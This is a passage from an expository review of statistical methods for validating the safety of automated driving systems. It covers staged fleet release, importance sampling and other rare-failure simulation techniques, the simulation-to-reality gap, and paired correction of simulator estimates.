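In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) show how this can happen even when the driving software improves. They trained a driving program in a simulator and saved it at five stages. They then tested each version in 2,400 simulated scenarios, with and without a separate monitor that detected obstacles by laser and braked. In traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often per kilometre than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. The monitor prevented 75% of the second version's crashes but only 60% of the fifth's, because training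 had mostly removed the kinds of crash that the monitor was good at preventing.

Without the monitor, even the fifth version of the simulated car crashed about once every two kilometres in that traffic, so we can't infer much about real vehicles from the percentages. Terrosi and colleagues present them only as proof that the effect exists. Its existence still weakens one of the best arguments for a strong prior, which is that engineers can verify a simple monitor once and then rely on it while the rest of the software changes. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the software and the monitor together after every change.

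A software fix can also fall short on public roads. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether a software update had stopped Waymo's robotaxis from driving past stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for the update reaching its whole fleet. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions. The reports give a count rather than a rate, and after the update the fleet may have driven more miles and people may have been more alert to the problem. Still, an assessor could hardly have assumed that the fix worked.

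Conservative inference can still be used when software updates might do harm. The assessor must state how often updates do harm, and the resulting doubt increases the number of miles the system must drive. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues propose basing that figure on experience with earlier changes that passed the same analysis.

This is a good answer in principle, but the figure is hard to obtain. If updates are counted like trials, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one update in 100 makes a car less safe requires 299 updates in a row that do not make it less safe. With weekly updates, that would take almost six years, and someone would have to drive each version far enough to know that it was no less safe. Analyzing the design can replace some of this history when engineers add a safety channel, but it helps much less when they retrain a neural network. Aghazadeh Chakherlou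 and colleagues note that a change meant to improve performance gives no reason to expect better safety.

### Releasing a system in stages

Before releasing ten vehicles for two months, a developer needs to know only that those ten will probably operate safely for that time, not that the design will be safe for billions of miles. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this idea to airliners. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, far too few to show that an aircraft type will be safe over tens of millions. They may be enough to justify flying a small fleet for the first six months, and the flights in those months then provide evidence for the next six.

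In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call this "confidence bootstrapping" and work out how fast a fleet may grow. The assessor states the probability that the design has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior, under which any fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear in the next stage. This gives the confidence horizon, the amount of future use over which the assessor can still have the required confidence that no mishap will happen.

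An assessor with a prior of 50% can be 95% confident only about a future period up to a fifth as long as the system's past operation. For a period as long as the past operation, the prior must be 82%, and for one five times as long, it must be 92%. For a period a hundred times as long, it must be 95%, so the past operation adds almost nothing to the prior.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If the horizon is five times past use, a fleet of constant size that has run for two months without a mishap can run for another ten. If vehicles join at a steady rate from the beginning, total use grows with the square of time, and the horizon lasts only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the period so far. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles operate for two years, which would cover the same five for another ten years. If the factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the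 horizon drops to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months.

The method suits vehicles with a simple task in a closed setting, such as trucks in a mine, where a design without dangerous faults is a realistic hope. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues replace "no fault" with a failure rate so low that it hardly matters over the period in question. A single mishap then destroys all the confidence the fleet has built up. They consider this reasonable early on, since an acceptably safe car should not have a serious accident in its first 100,000 kilometres. But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if its cars are safe enough, so the approach works only for the early stages.

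Their calculation also assumes the vehicle stays the same from one stage to the next. Miles from an earlier version can still count if the developer shows convincingly that the update did not reduce safety. Bishop and colleagues had not yet worked out how to combine the doubt about each update with the growth of the fleet, a situation a robotaxi company faces when it adds cars and changes their software at the same time.

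## How simulation estimates rare failures

Crashes are as rare in a realistic simulation as in real traffic, so the simulation uses nearly all its computing time on uneventful driving. Statisticians have several ways to make simulated crashes more common and still estimate how often they would happen on real roads, provided the simulator is accurate.

### Plain random simulation

The simplest method is to draw each run at random from a model of normal traffic, in which every event is as likely as on the road, and to estimate the crash probability by dividing the number of crashes by the number of runs. If each run has a crash probability p, the expected number of crashes in n runs is np, with a standard deviation of about √(np). The relative error, which is the standard error divided by the true value, is therefore about 1/√(np). Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 crashes, or about 100 million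 runs if one run in a million ends in a crash.

At one minute of computing per run, 100 million runs would take one computer 190 years, or 1,000 computers ten weeks. Testing a car ten times safer takes ten times as many runs. Even the largest simulation programmes are small by this standard. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) put Waymo's total at 15 billion simulated miles, more than any other company's. Waymo had built up that total over years, while Kalra and Paddock's test for a 20% lower death rate needs 11 billion miles with a single version of the software.

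### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers simulate dangerous events more often than they occur and weight the results to correct for it. Let P(x) be the probability of run x in normal traffic, and let I(x) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability is the sum of P(x)I(x) over all possible runs. Multiplying and dividing each term by another probability, q(x), leaves the sum unchanged:

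p = Σ P(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · I(x)

The right-hand side is the average of I(x) · P(x)/q(x) over runs drawn from q. Testers can therefore draw runs from a distribution they choose, as long as they weight each crash by P(x)/q(x). If they simulate a situation 1,000 times more often than it occurs under P, each crash in that situation counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in 1 run in 100,000, and one in ten of these cut-ins causes a crash. If nothing else causes crashes, the crash probability is again one in a million. The testers now put a dangerous cut-in into half of all runs.

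| | Runs with a dangerous cut-in | Ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Share in normal traffic | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |
| Share in the simulation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of a crash | 0.00002 | about 2 |
| Expected number in 1,900 runs | 950 | 950 |
| Expected crashes | 95 | 0 |

Adding up the weights of the 95 crashes and dividing by 1,900 runs gives one in a million, the right answer. The precision of this estimate depends on how much the contributions of individual runs vary. Each run contributes 0.00002 with a probability of 5% and otherwise nothing, so the variance of its contribution is 0.05 × 0.00002² − (10⁻⁶)², or 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 19 times the square of its mean. Averaging over n runs divides the variance by n, so a relative error of 10% takes 19/0.1² = 1,900 runs, compared with 100 million for plain simulation.

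If every run included a cut-in, 900 runs would be enough, but the estimate would miss any crashes that happen in runs without one. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) give the general condition. The weighted average is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, if q(x) is above zero for every run that can occur and can end in a crash.

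### A failure nobody suspected

The testers in the example met that condition, but their estimate could still be badly wrong. Suppose the software has a second fault, unknown to them, that causes a crash in one ordinary run in a million. The true crash probability is then two in a million. The simulation contains only 950 ordinary runs, so the chance of seeing one of these crashes is about 0.1%. The testers will almost certainly report a crash probability of one in a million, half the true figure, with a relative error of 10%. That error doesn't reflect the second fault because they calculate it from the spread of their results, which probably include no crashes caused by that fault.

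The estimate is still unbiased, because rare overestimates balance the underestimates. In about one in a thousand such studies, a crash occurs in an ordinary run with a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to more than 500 times the true value. An unbiased estimate is of little use to someone who runs the study once, because they will most likely get an underestimate.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) shows that with a poorly chosen q and too few runs, the method either produces no failures or settles on the probability of only some of them. Practitioners often use the sample variance to decide whether they have done enough runs, but it can look acceptable even when this happens.

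Once the second fault exists, reaching a true relative error of 10% takes about 50 million runs, the same number plain simulation would need. With 950 ordinary runs and no crash among them, the rule of three lets the testers rule out only crash probabilities above about 1 in 317. Ruling out one in a million would take 3 million ordinary runs. That is still far fewer than 100 million, but it is more realistic than 1,900 for a tester who doesn't already know where all the failures are.

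Some statisticians want to replace the usual error bar with a bound that holds for any number of runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with such a guarantee and discusses inequalities that provide one. Hoeffding's inequality, for instance, uses the largest possible contribution from a run, 2 in this case, instead of the spread in the results. For the 1,900 runs, it gives a valid 95% upper bound of 5.6 crashes per 100 runs, which is 56,000 times the estimate.

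### The Michigan method

The run in the example contains one event, but a run in real traffic contains hundreds of decisions by many drivers, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. Suppose testers raise the probability of some manoeuvre from 10% to 20% at every decision. The average squared weight, which largely determines how many runs they need, is 1.0625 for one decision. Each further decision multiplies it by 1.0625 again, so it reaches 1.6 billion after 350 decisions. Statisticians call this degeneracy, and *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) cites earlier work on it in reliability engineering.

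Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan simulated highway traffic in which neighbouring vehicles made about 350 to 380 manoeuvres per mile. Their 2021 method alters only the few decisions that matter. This approach is plausible for road traffic because most crashes involve few vehicles and develop quickly. In the United States in 2018, 91.5% of fatal injuries in traffic crashes occurred in those involving one or two vehicles. With six altered decisions instead of 350, the average squared weight in the example above is 1.4.

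The method starts with a model of normal traffic. The group took 186 million data points, recorded on highways in dry daylight, from two large studies of everyday driving. For each kind of situation, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration and braking. Once per second, the simulation draws a manoeuvre at random for each vehicle, using the proportions for that vehicle's situation.

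At each step, the program then calculates the criticality of every manoeuvre open to every nearby vehicle, which is the manoeuvre's probability in normal traffic multiplied by the probability that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. A manoeuvre therefore scores zero if no driver would make it or if it is harmless. The vehicle with the highest total criticality becomes the adversary for that step, and the others drive normally. The adversary also chooses its manoeuvre normally with probability ε, and otherwise chooses in proportion to criticality. Since q is never less than εP, no altered decision can multiply the weight by more than 1/ε, which is 2 for the group's suggested ε of 0.5.

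The adversaries changed only about 1.6% of the manoeuvres around the test car. For the safer of two driving programs, the group needed 23,200 runs of 400 metres each, compared with 141 million in normal simulated traffic. They required a 90% confidence interval of 30% either side of the estimate, which is looser than the 10% relative error in the worked example.

To calculate criticality, the program has to predict how the test car will react. Testers usually can't look inside that car's software, so the group used standard models of human car-following and lane-changing as a stand-in. They present errors in the stand-in as an efficiency problem, since a bad prediction means more runs. But if the real car has an unsuspected failure in a situation that the stand-in handles safely, no adversary appears, and the failure stays as rare as in plain simulation. A tester who stops after 23,200 runs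 would probably not see it.

In 2023 the group replaced the criticality formula with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to choose which manoeuvre to make and when. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because nearly all the training data came from moments irrelevant to crashes. The group's "dense" version deletes those moments and joins the remaining ones. In the basic highway test, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

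That test took 91,000 runs on average, compared with 190 million in normal traffic. For 25-kilometre trips, it took 1,800 runs instead of 1.7 million. These results depend on the weights. In the basic test, the adversaries caused a crash in 0.3% of runs, or one every 125 kilometres. After weighting, the estimate agreed with the rate in normal simulated traffic, which was one crash every 2.5 million kilometres.

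When the network learned from runs generated with its own latest settings, it caused more and more crashes during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues avoided this by generating the training runs with a separate, fixed rule. They could detect the error only because they knew the correct crash rate from 234 million runs in normal simulated traffic. That comparison is good evidence that the method works for the simple driving programs they tested, but the same comparison is hardly feasible for the full software of a real car, which takes far longer to simulate.

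Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the group's latest version, the Driving Intelligence Test, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. The test covers city streets with traffic lights and roundabouts. Recorded driving contains too few crashes to show how they happen, so the designers add human error to the traffic model. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small probability of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. The designers adjust the probabilities of different errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembles that in official statistics.

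Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Part II* of the same study to test Autoware, an open-source driving program. From about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, around 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles. They gave the program the true positions of all other road users, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by faulty perception.

A crash rate that high is an easy test of importance sampling. Plain simulation needs about 30 crashes to reach the precision that the group used in 2021 and 2023, and Autoware would have that many in 10,000 miles. Importance sampling would be more useful for a car as safe as a human driver, which would need 10 million miles to have 30 crashes. But its estimates would also be much harder to check, because the 3,500 laps took 936 hours on several cloud servers, and a million laps would take 30 years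 at that pace.

The test was more informative about individual faults. At one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes tried to plan a new path around a car edging in and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. Liu and colleagues reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light to give way to a car facing a red light, because its predictions of other cars' movements ignored traffic lights.

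### Estimating from near misses

Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. Testers might start with 5,000 normal runs, rank them by how close the car came to a crash, and keep the closest tenth. They make small random changes to those 500 runs, accepting changes according to how likely they are in normal traffic and rejecting any run that comes less close to a crash than all of the original 500. Once they have 5,000 runs again, they keep the closest tenth and repeat the process. Multiplying the shares from each round gives the estimated crash probability, so six rounds of one tenth give one in a million. In the best case, estimating that probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 30,000 runs, but in practice it takes more because runs with a common ancestor resemble one another.

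Testers don't have to know in advance which events are dangerous, but they need a measure of how close each run came to failure. Distance to the nearest car works well for cut-ins. It would help less with Autoware's fault at the roundabout if the program behaved normally until the other car reached the exact position that triggered the fault. Runs in which the car came just short of that position would look no more dangerous than others, and testers might discard them in the first round. A system may also have several unrelated kinds of failure. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling to deal with them.

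Extreme value estimation also relies on how close the car comes to a crash, but testers extrapolate from near misses instead of simulating crashes. Suppose a car passes within 2 metres of a pedestrian 1,000 times per million miles, within 1.5 metres 100 times, and within 1 metre 10 times. If the number keeps falling tenfold with each half-metre, the car will hit a pedestrian about once in 10 million miles. In practice, analysts fit a probability distribution designed for extreme values to the closest encounters, using data from real roads or a simulator.

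*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Åsljung and others, who applied the method to everyday driving. The predicted collision rates were consistent with traffic statistics and required much less driving than counting failures would, but they depended heavily on the measure of closeness the analysts chose. The method extrapolates from near misses to crashes, which assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. A car that brakes a little late for pedestrians will have many near misses for each collision, but one that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian may have almost none before it hits someone.

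Betschinske and colleagues also considered importance sampling on real roads, where testers would drive difficult routes more often than customers do and weight the results to correct for this. They found no published attempt at this. Testers would have to know how often each relevant combination of road, weather and traffic occurs in normal use, and they might choose routes where earlier failures had occurred only by chance.

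### Searching for failures

Many simulation tools are built to find failures, not to estimate how often they occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims. Falsification looks for any sequence of events that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability in normal use. Failure probability estimation adds up the probabilities of all failures, and is the only one of the three that gives a failure rate.

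A search can find failures in relatively few simulation runs. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested a program that plans a car's path on a straight two-lane highway. After a few initial runs, they fitted a statistical model that predicts how dangerous each untested combination of speeds and positions would be, and how uncertain that prediction is. They used the model to choose each later run, then updated it with the result. The search found every known cluster of failures with between a tenth and a hundredth of the runs that testing every combination took.

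Such a search targets crashes, so 300 crashes in 1,000 runs do not imply a 30% crash rate. All 300 may come from one fault in a situation that customers will never meet. A second car with only 30 crashes isn't necessarily safer, since the search may have been worse at finding its crashes. Testers usually can't correct the count afterwards either. Importance sampling works because they know the probability q(x) with which they drew each run, but a search that always picks the most promising run has no such probability to put in the formula.

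The same caution applies to deliberately hard tests. Liu and colleagues also tested Autoware in a set of fixed scenarios, and 79% of the tests in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk ended in a collision. That shows a serious weakness but, like other results from staged tests, it isn't a collision rate for normal driving, because the researchers left out trivial cases and sampled difficult ones more densely.

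Some of the crashes that a search finds are unavoidable. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, checked whether a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided each crash in the same situation. The model driver avoided 89% of the crashes found by their own search method, which aims for avoidable crashes, and about half that share for the best of the other methods they tried. The
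 result depends on which model driver is used, since a Japanese version avoided 80% and a third model avoided 97%. Removing unavoidable crashes makes sense for developers who want to fix faults, but an estimate of the total crash rate has to keep them because human crash statistics include them too.

Some methods both find failures and estimate their probability. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that estimating a failure probability also turns up individual failures, including the most likely one. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) start instead with a search for failures that updates its predictions as results come in. They draw a fixed share of the runs from normal conditions and show that the search will therefore eventually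 cover every failure. This can take many runs, however. In the cut-in example, half the runs were drawn from normal conditions, and 1,900 runs were still far too few to reveal the second fault.

A search can also improve a later estimate. Suppose a search finds the second fault in that example, and its trigger, like the cut-in, occurs in 1 run in 100,000 and causes a crash one time in ten. The testers can then simulate cut-ins in a third of the runs, the new trigger in another third and ordinary driving in the rest. If there isn't a third fault, about 1,400 runs are now enough to estimate the full crash probability of two in a million with a relative error of 10%.

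## How far simulated results hold in the real world

Importance sampling and the other methods for rare failures estimate how often a car crashes in the simulator. The car may crash more or less often on the road, and we cannot tell whether it does by running the simulator for longer.

Suppose a car crashes in three of every million runs on real roads, but a flaw in the simulator makes it crash in only one of every million simulated runs. The table shows what testers would typically find.

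| Simulated runs | Crashes | 95% interval, in crashes per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

Only the smallest study gives an interval wide enough to include the true rate of three. More runs reduce the sampling error, which comes from chance, but not the model error, which is the difference between the simulated rate of one and the true rate of three. Importance sampling would reduce the sampling error faster, but it would also leave the model error unchanged.

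Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the difference between a simulated estimate and a road estimate as a sum of three errors: sampling error in the simulator, the simulator's own bias, and sampling error on the road. More simulated runs reduce the first error and more road tests reduce the third, but the bias changes only if someone changes the simulator.

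The simulation gap, or reality gap, is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the real world. A simulator that is too easy gives engineers false confidence, and one that is too hard sends them looking for faults the system doesn't have. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap. Of these, 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies used measures from more than one of four groups: sensors and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Showing only that simulated images look realistic, for example, doesn't establish that a car would brake at the same moment in simulation and on the road.

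### Sensors and vehicle dynamics

Simulated sensor data is usually cleaner than real data. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), many simulators assume an ideal pinhole camera and often ignore delays and satellite signals that arrive by more than one path. Practitioners interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) considered perception particularly difficult to test in simulation because lighting, shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce. They thought a simulator could be good enough for testing how a car plans its path but unsuitable for testing its perception.

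Testers can check simulated sensors by running the same driving software on a real recording and a simulated copy of the same scene, then comparing what it does. *RealEngine* (2025) reports such a test with two driving programs that use cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The scores for their planned paths differed by about 1% between real and simulated data. However, the programs planned paths without driving them, so small errors could not build up. An average score can also miss rare failures. If a fault made the car overlook a pedestrian in one real scene in 10,000 but did not appear in simulation, the average would differ by 0.01% at most.

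Some of the measured gap between simulated and real results may come from differences in sensors rather than from simulation itself. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared vehicle detection on simulated and real data and found a loss of accuracy, mostly due to differences in the sensor data. Accuracy also falls when engineers move software between two real cars with different sensors. A fair test of a simulator therefore needs simulated sensors that match those of the car under test.

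To check simulated vehicle dynamics, testers send the same steering, throttle and brake commands to the real and simulated vehicles and compare how they move. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) develops a method that uses samples of this kind to calculate, for every state and command, a limit on how far a model's prediction can lie from the average behaviour of a noisier system. The method also gives the probability that these limits hold. Denser sampling makes the limits tighter.

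In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a four-legged robot 200 different speed commands, each for two seconds, and recorded how closely it followed them in reality and in simulation. The correlation between the real and simulated errors was 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 none. The simulator was therefore almost useless for predicting which commands the real robot would follow badly. Wheels are probably easier to simulate than legs, so the result is weak evidence about cars, but the same test would work for them.

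Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to separate the two sources of error. They ran hundreds of tests of lane keeping and obstacle avoidance with a small model car on indoor tracks, in four settings:

- full simulation;
- a real car that received simulated sensor data;
- a real car with real sensor data, into which the researchers inserted virtual objects;
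- a fully real test.

Differences in perception between simulation and reality changed the model car's driving more than differences in dynamics did. Tests that added virtual objects to real sensor data came closest to the real tests. The fully simulated car also varied less from run to run than the real one. However, a model car on a track a few metres long can't reproduce how tyres behave in an emergency stop on a wet motorway, where dynamics might matter more.

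### Other road users and their reactions

A traffic simulator that contains only simulated human drivers should produce crashes at roughly the same rate as real traffic. In the simulated town used for the Michigan group's Driving Intelligence Test, Liu and colleagues counted 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data for 2016 to 2021.

This agreement arises partly because the designers had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to fit crash statistics. Predicting the crash rate in another city, without further adjustment, would be a stronger test. Liu and colleagues also had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights. Even a perfect match would show only that the simulation reproduces crashes among human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car.

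Simulated drivers' reactions are harder to check than their ordinary driving. The simplest simulators replay recorded traffic, so a simulated car keeps to its recorded path even if the tested car is in the way. The nuPlan benchmark, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), also offers cars that follow their lane and adjust their speed to the vehicles around them. Its designers chose not to make pedestrians and cyclists react, because their behaviour is hard to model.

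Simulated results depend heavily on whether the surrounding traffic is replayed or reacts to the tested car. Luo and colleagues compared the two in nuPlan scenes at intersections, using measures that included whether the tested car came within one second of a collision. Across scenes, the correlation on this measure between the two kinds of traffic was only about 0.43, so a scene that was dangerous with one was often harmless with the other.

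The choice of model for reacting traffic can also change which driving program scores higher. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's rule-following cars with cars that had learned from data how to react, and retested the same programs. The table gives their scores out of 100 on a set of hard scenes.

| | Rule-following traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, a program based on rules | 75 | 67 |
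| PlanTF, a learned program | 60 | 73 |
| The path a human driver actually took | 69 | 86 |

The last row suggests that the learned traffic is more realistic. A human drove that path in real traffic, so when it scores badly, the problem is more likely to be in the simulated traffic than in the path. But this evidence is indirect and compares two simulators with each other. To measure directly how simulated reactions differ from real ones, testers would need recordings of people encountering the automated car itself, which are scarce before it goes on the road.

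### What the Michigan track tests could check

In Part II of their study, Liu and colleagues moved their tests from the simulator to a real track. They had first tested Autoware on 14 basic skills in simulation, counting a skill as failed if any run had a collision. Autoware passed six, including following another car and obeying traffic lights, but it drove very cautiously in most of them. When another car cut in, for example, it overreacted in about 80% of cases.

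The group then installed Autoware in a Lincoln sedan and drove it around the test track among virtual cars. The Lincoln was alone on the track, and a computer sent Autoware the positions of the virtual cars. Over several laps, the Lincoln had various crashes with them, which Liu and colleagues describe as consistent with the simulation. In one, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it.

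This agreement is only limited evidence that the simulation is realistic. The virtual cars came from the same traffic model as before, and Autoware again did not have to detect them. The track test could therefore reveal errors in the simulated vehicle and its controls, but hardly any in the simulated sensors or traffic. Liu and colleagues name sensor data and human behaviour as the two main sources of the simulation gap. They also report no crash rate from the track to compare with the simulated rate.

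Liu and colleagues ran a more realistic test with a Tesla Model 3 using its Full Self-Driving software. The car had to use its own cameras to detect a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing the road, both on low robotic platforms that it could drive over without damage. It passed all ten cases. Even if the ten were a random sample of such encounters, they would show with 95% confidence only that the car passes at least 74% of them. Autoware had collided in more than half of the simulated cases of both kinds, but the Tesla runs different software, so comparing the two results doesn't test the simulator's accuracy. Liu and colleagues present the track tests as a demonstration, limited by their resources, that the method works with real cars.

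### Correcting a simulator with paired tests

If testers run the same cases with the same software in simulation and in the real world, they can measure the simulator's error and subtract it from the simulated results. For example, if an automated parking system completes 92% of 10,000 simulated attempts without help, testers could pick 100 of these cases at random and set each one up in a real car park.

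| | Real attempt succeeds | Real attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attempt succeeds | 82 | 8 |
| Simulated attempt fails | 2 | 8 |

In these 100 cases, the system succeeds 90 times in the simulator and 84 times in reality, so the mean difference, real minus simulated, is −6 percentage points. Adding it to the simulated average gives a corrected estimate of 86%. In general, with N simulated results f and n pairs of a real result Y and a simulated one, the estimate is

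(1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f).

The correction works because the simulator's average error on randomly chosen cases is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all cases. The corrected figure is therefore right on average however bad the simulator is. A good simulator makes it more precise. The 95% interval around the 86% estimate extends about 6 points either way, compared with 7 points for the 100 real attempts alone. Without a simulator, testers would need about 138 real attempts to match that precision.

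The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. Luo and colleagues use a version that weights the simulated results to make the estimate as precise as possible. With unlimited simulation, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its value for the real tests alone. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, 0.5 leaves 75%, and the four-legged robot's correlation of 0.07 leaves more than 99%.

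In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested paired correction on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. The arm handled 60 objects both in reality and in simulation, and up to 700 more in simulation only. For a program whose real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.72, the 90% interval for its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The method required over a quarter fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed to reach that width. For a second program, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was about a fifth. When the researchers removed one difficult starting position, the second program's correlation dropped to −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped.

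Adding more than about 5,000 simulated trials hardly narrowed the interval further, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

The results for driving were much better. Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, estimated how close a car came to other vehicles on average. They paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulations of the same scenes and added 781 simulated drives. The correlation between the simulated and real distances was 0.995, and the correction reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real drives to get the same precision. The match was probably so close because the simulator rebuilt each scene from the recording of the real drive.

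Badithela and colleagues tested this version of the method with one simulator standing in for reality, so that they could work out the true answer. As they added simulated trials, the method's intervals could contain the true answer less often than the stated confidence required. Their own method avoids this by using intervals that are valid for any number of trials.

Several studies from 2026 extend the idea. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) does not need paired data. It trains a neural network to predict real results from whatever data a developer has, such as simulations, records of earlier software versions and drives in other cities, then corrects the predictions with real tests kept out of the training. This reduced the variance by up to 38%. The method works even if the network is biased, but the real tests must come from the conditions in which the system will operate. *Beyond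 Binary Success* (2026) uses paired correction for delicate work by robot arms. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) combines a few real trials with simulated data, and a follow-up, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), gives bounds on real performance. In tests that included a humanoid robot, its bounds were the tightest in nearly every task.

### Why crashes resist pairing

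All of these studies estimate either averages of quantities measured in every trial or rates of fairly common failures. Crashes are too rare for that, and too dangerous to stage with real people. In the example at the start of this section, the real car crashes in three runs per million and the simulated car in one run per million. If testers pair 1,000 real runs with 1,000 simulated ones, there is a 99.6% chance that neither car crashes. The mean difference is then zero, and the "corrected" estimate is still one crash per million runs.

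With enough paired runs, the correction would work, but it would save little real driving. Even if every simulated crash also happened in reality, estimating the real crash rate with a relative error of 10% would take about 22 million paired runs, compared with 33 million real runs alone. The saving is small because the simulator misses two-thirds of the real crashes, which only real driving can reveal.

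Testers can pair more common events instead, such as hard braking or near misses, or stage emergencies with dummies on a track. They still have to extrapolate from near misses to crashes, or from staged emergencies to those in traffic. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers average performance, not the rare extremes that matter most for safety. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it.

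Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario testing needs a statistical account of how faithful the simulator is, because without one, a claim based on simulated scenarios contains an error of unknown size. They propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity, which a simulator has if its estimate of the failure probability per scenario is within a chosen tolerance of the road estimate, at a chosen confidence level.

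In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator needs 95% confidence that its near-miss rate is within 2 percentage points of the road rate. It fails, because the confidence is only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios, with 102 near misses in total, raises the confidence to 91%, which is still too low. Engineers then improve the simulator, and it passes with 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

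The example also shows that a precise simulated result can easily mislead. Most of the improvement from 83% to 91% came from a chance rise in the simulated rate. If that rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the figure to only 84%, because most of the uncertainty came from the 500 road scenarios. The final interval covers only sampling error in the simulator. With a tolerance of 2 points, the real rate could be from about 0.8% to 4.8%. The 500 road scenarios alone gave a range of 1.8% to 5%, so the 50,000 simulated scenarios did not narrow it.

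For crashes, the check could give false confidence in the simulator. A small road sample will usually contain no crashes, so it would perfectly match a simulator that never produces any. Zhao and colleagues warn about this and add that a simulator can match the total failure rate while producing quite different failures. They propose combining the statistics with evidence about the simulator's physics and how carefully its developers built it, in a Bayesian argument that they leave to future work. They also suggest treating missed hazards differently from false ones, because missing a real hazard is far worse.

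### Reconstructing real crashes

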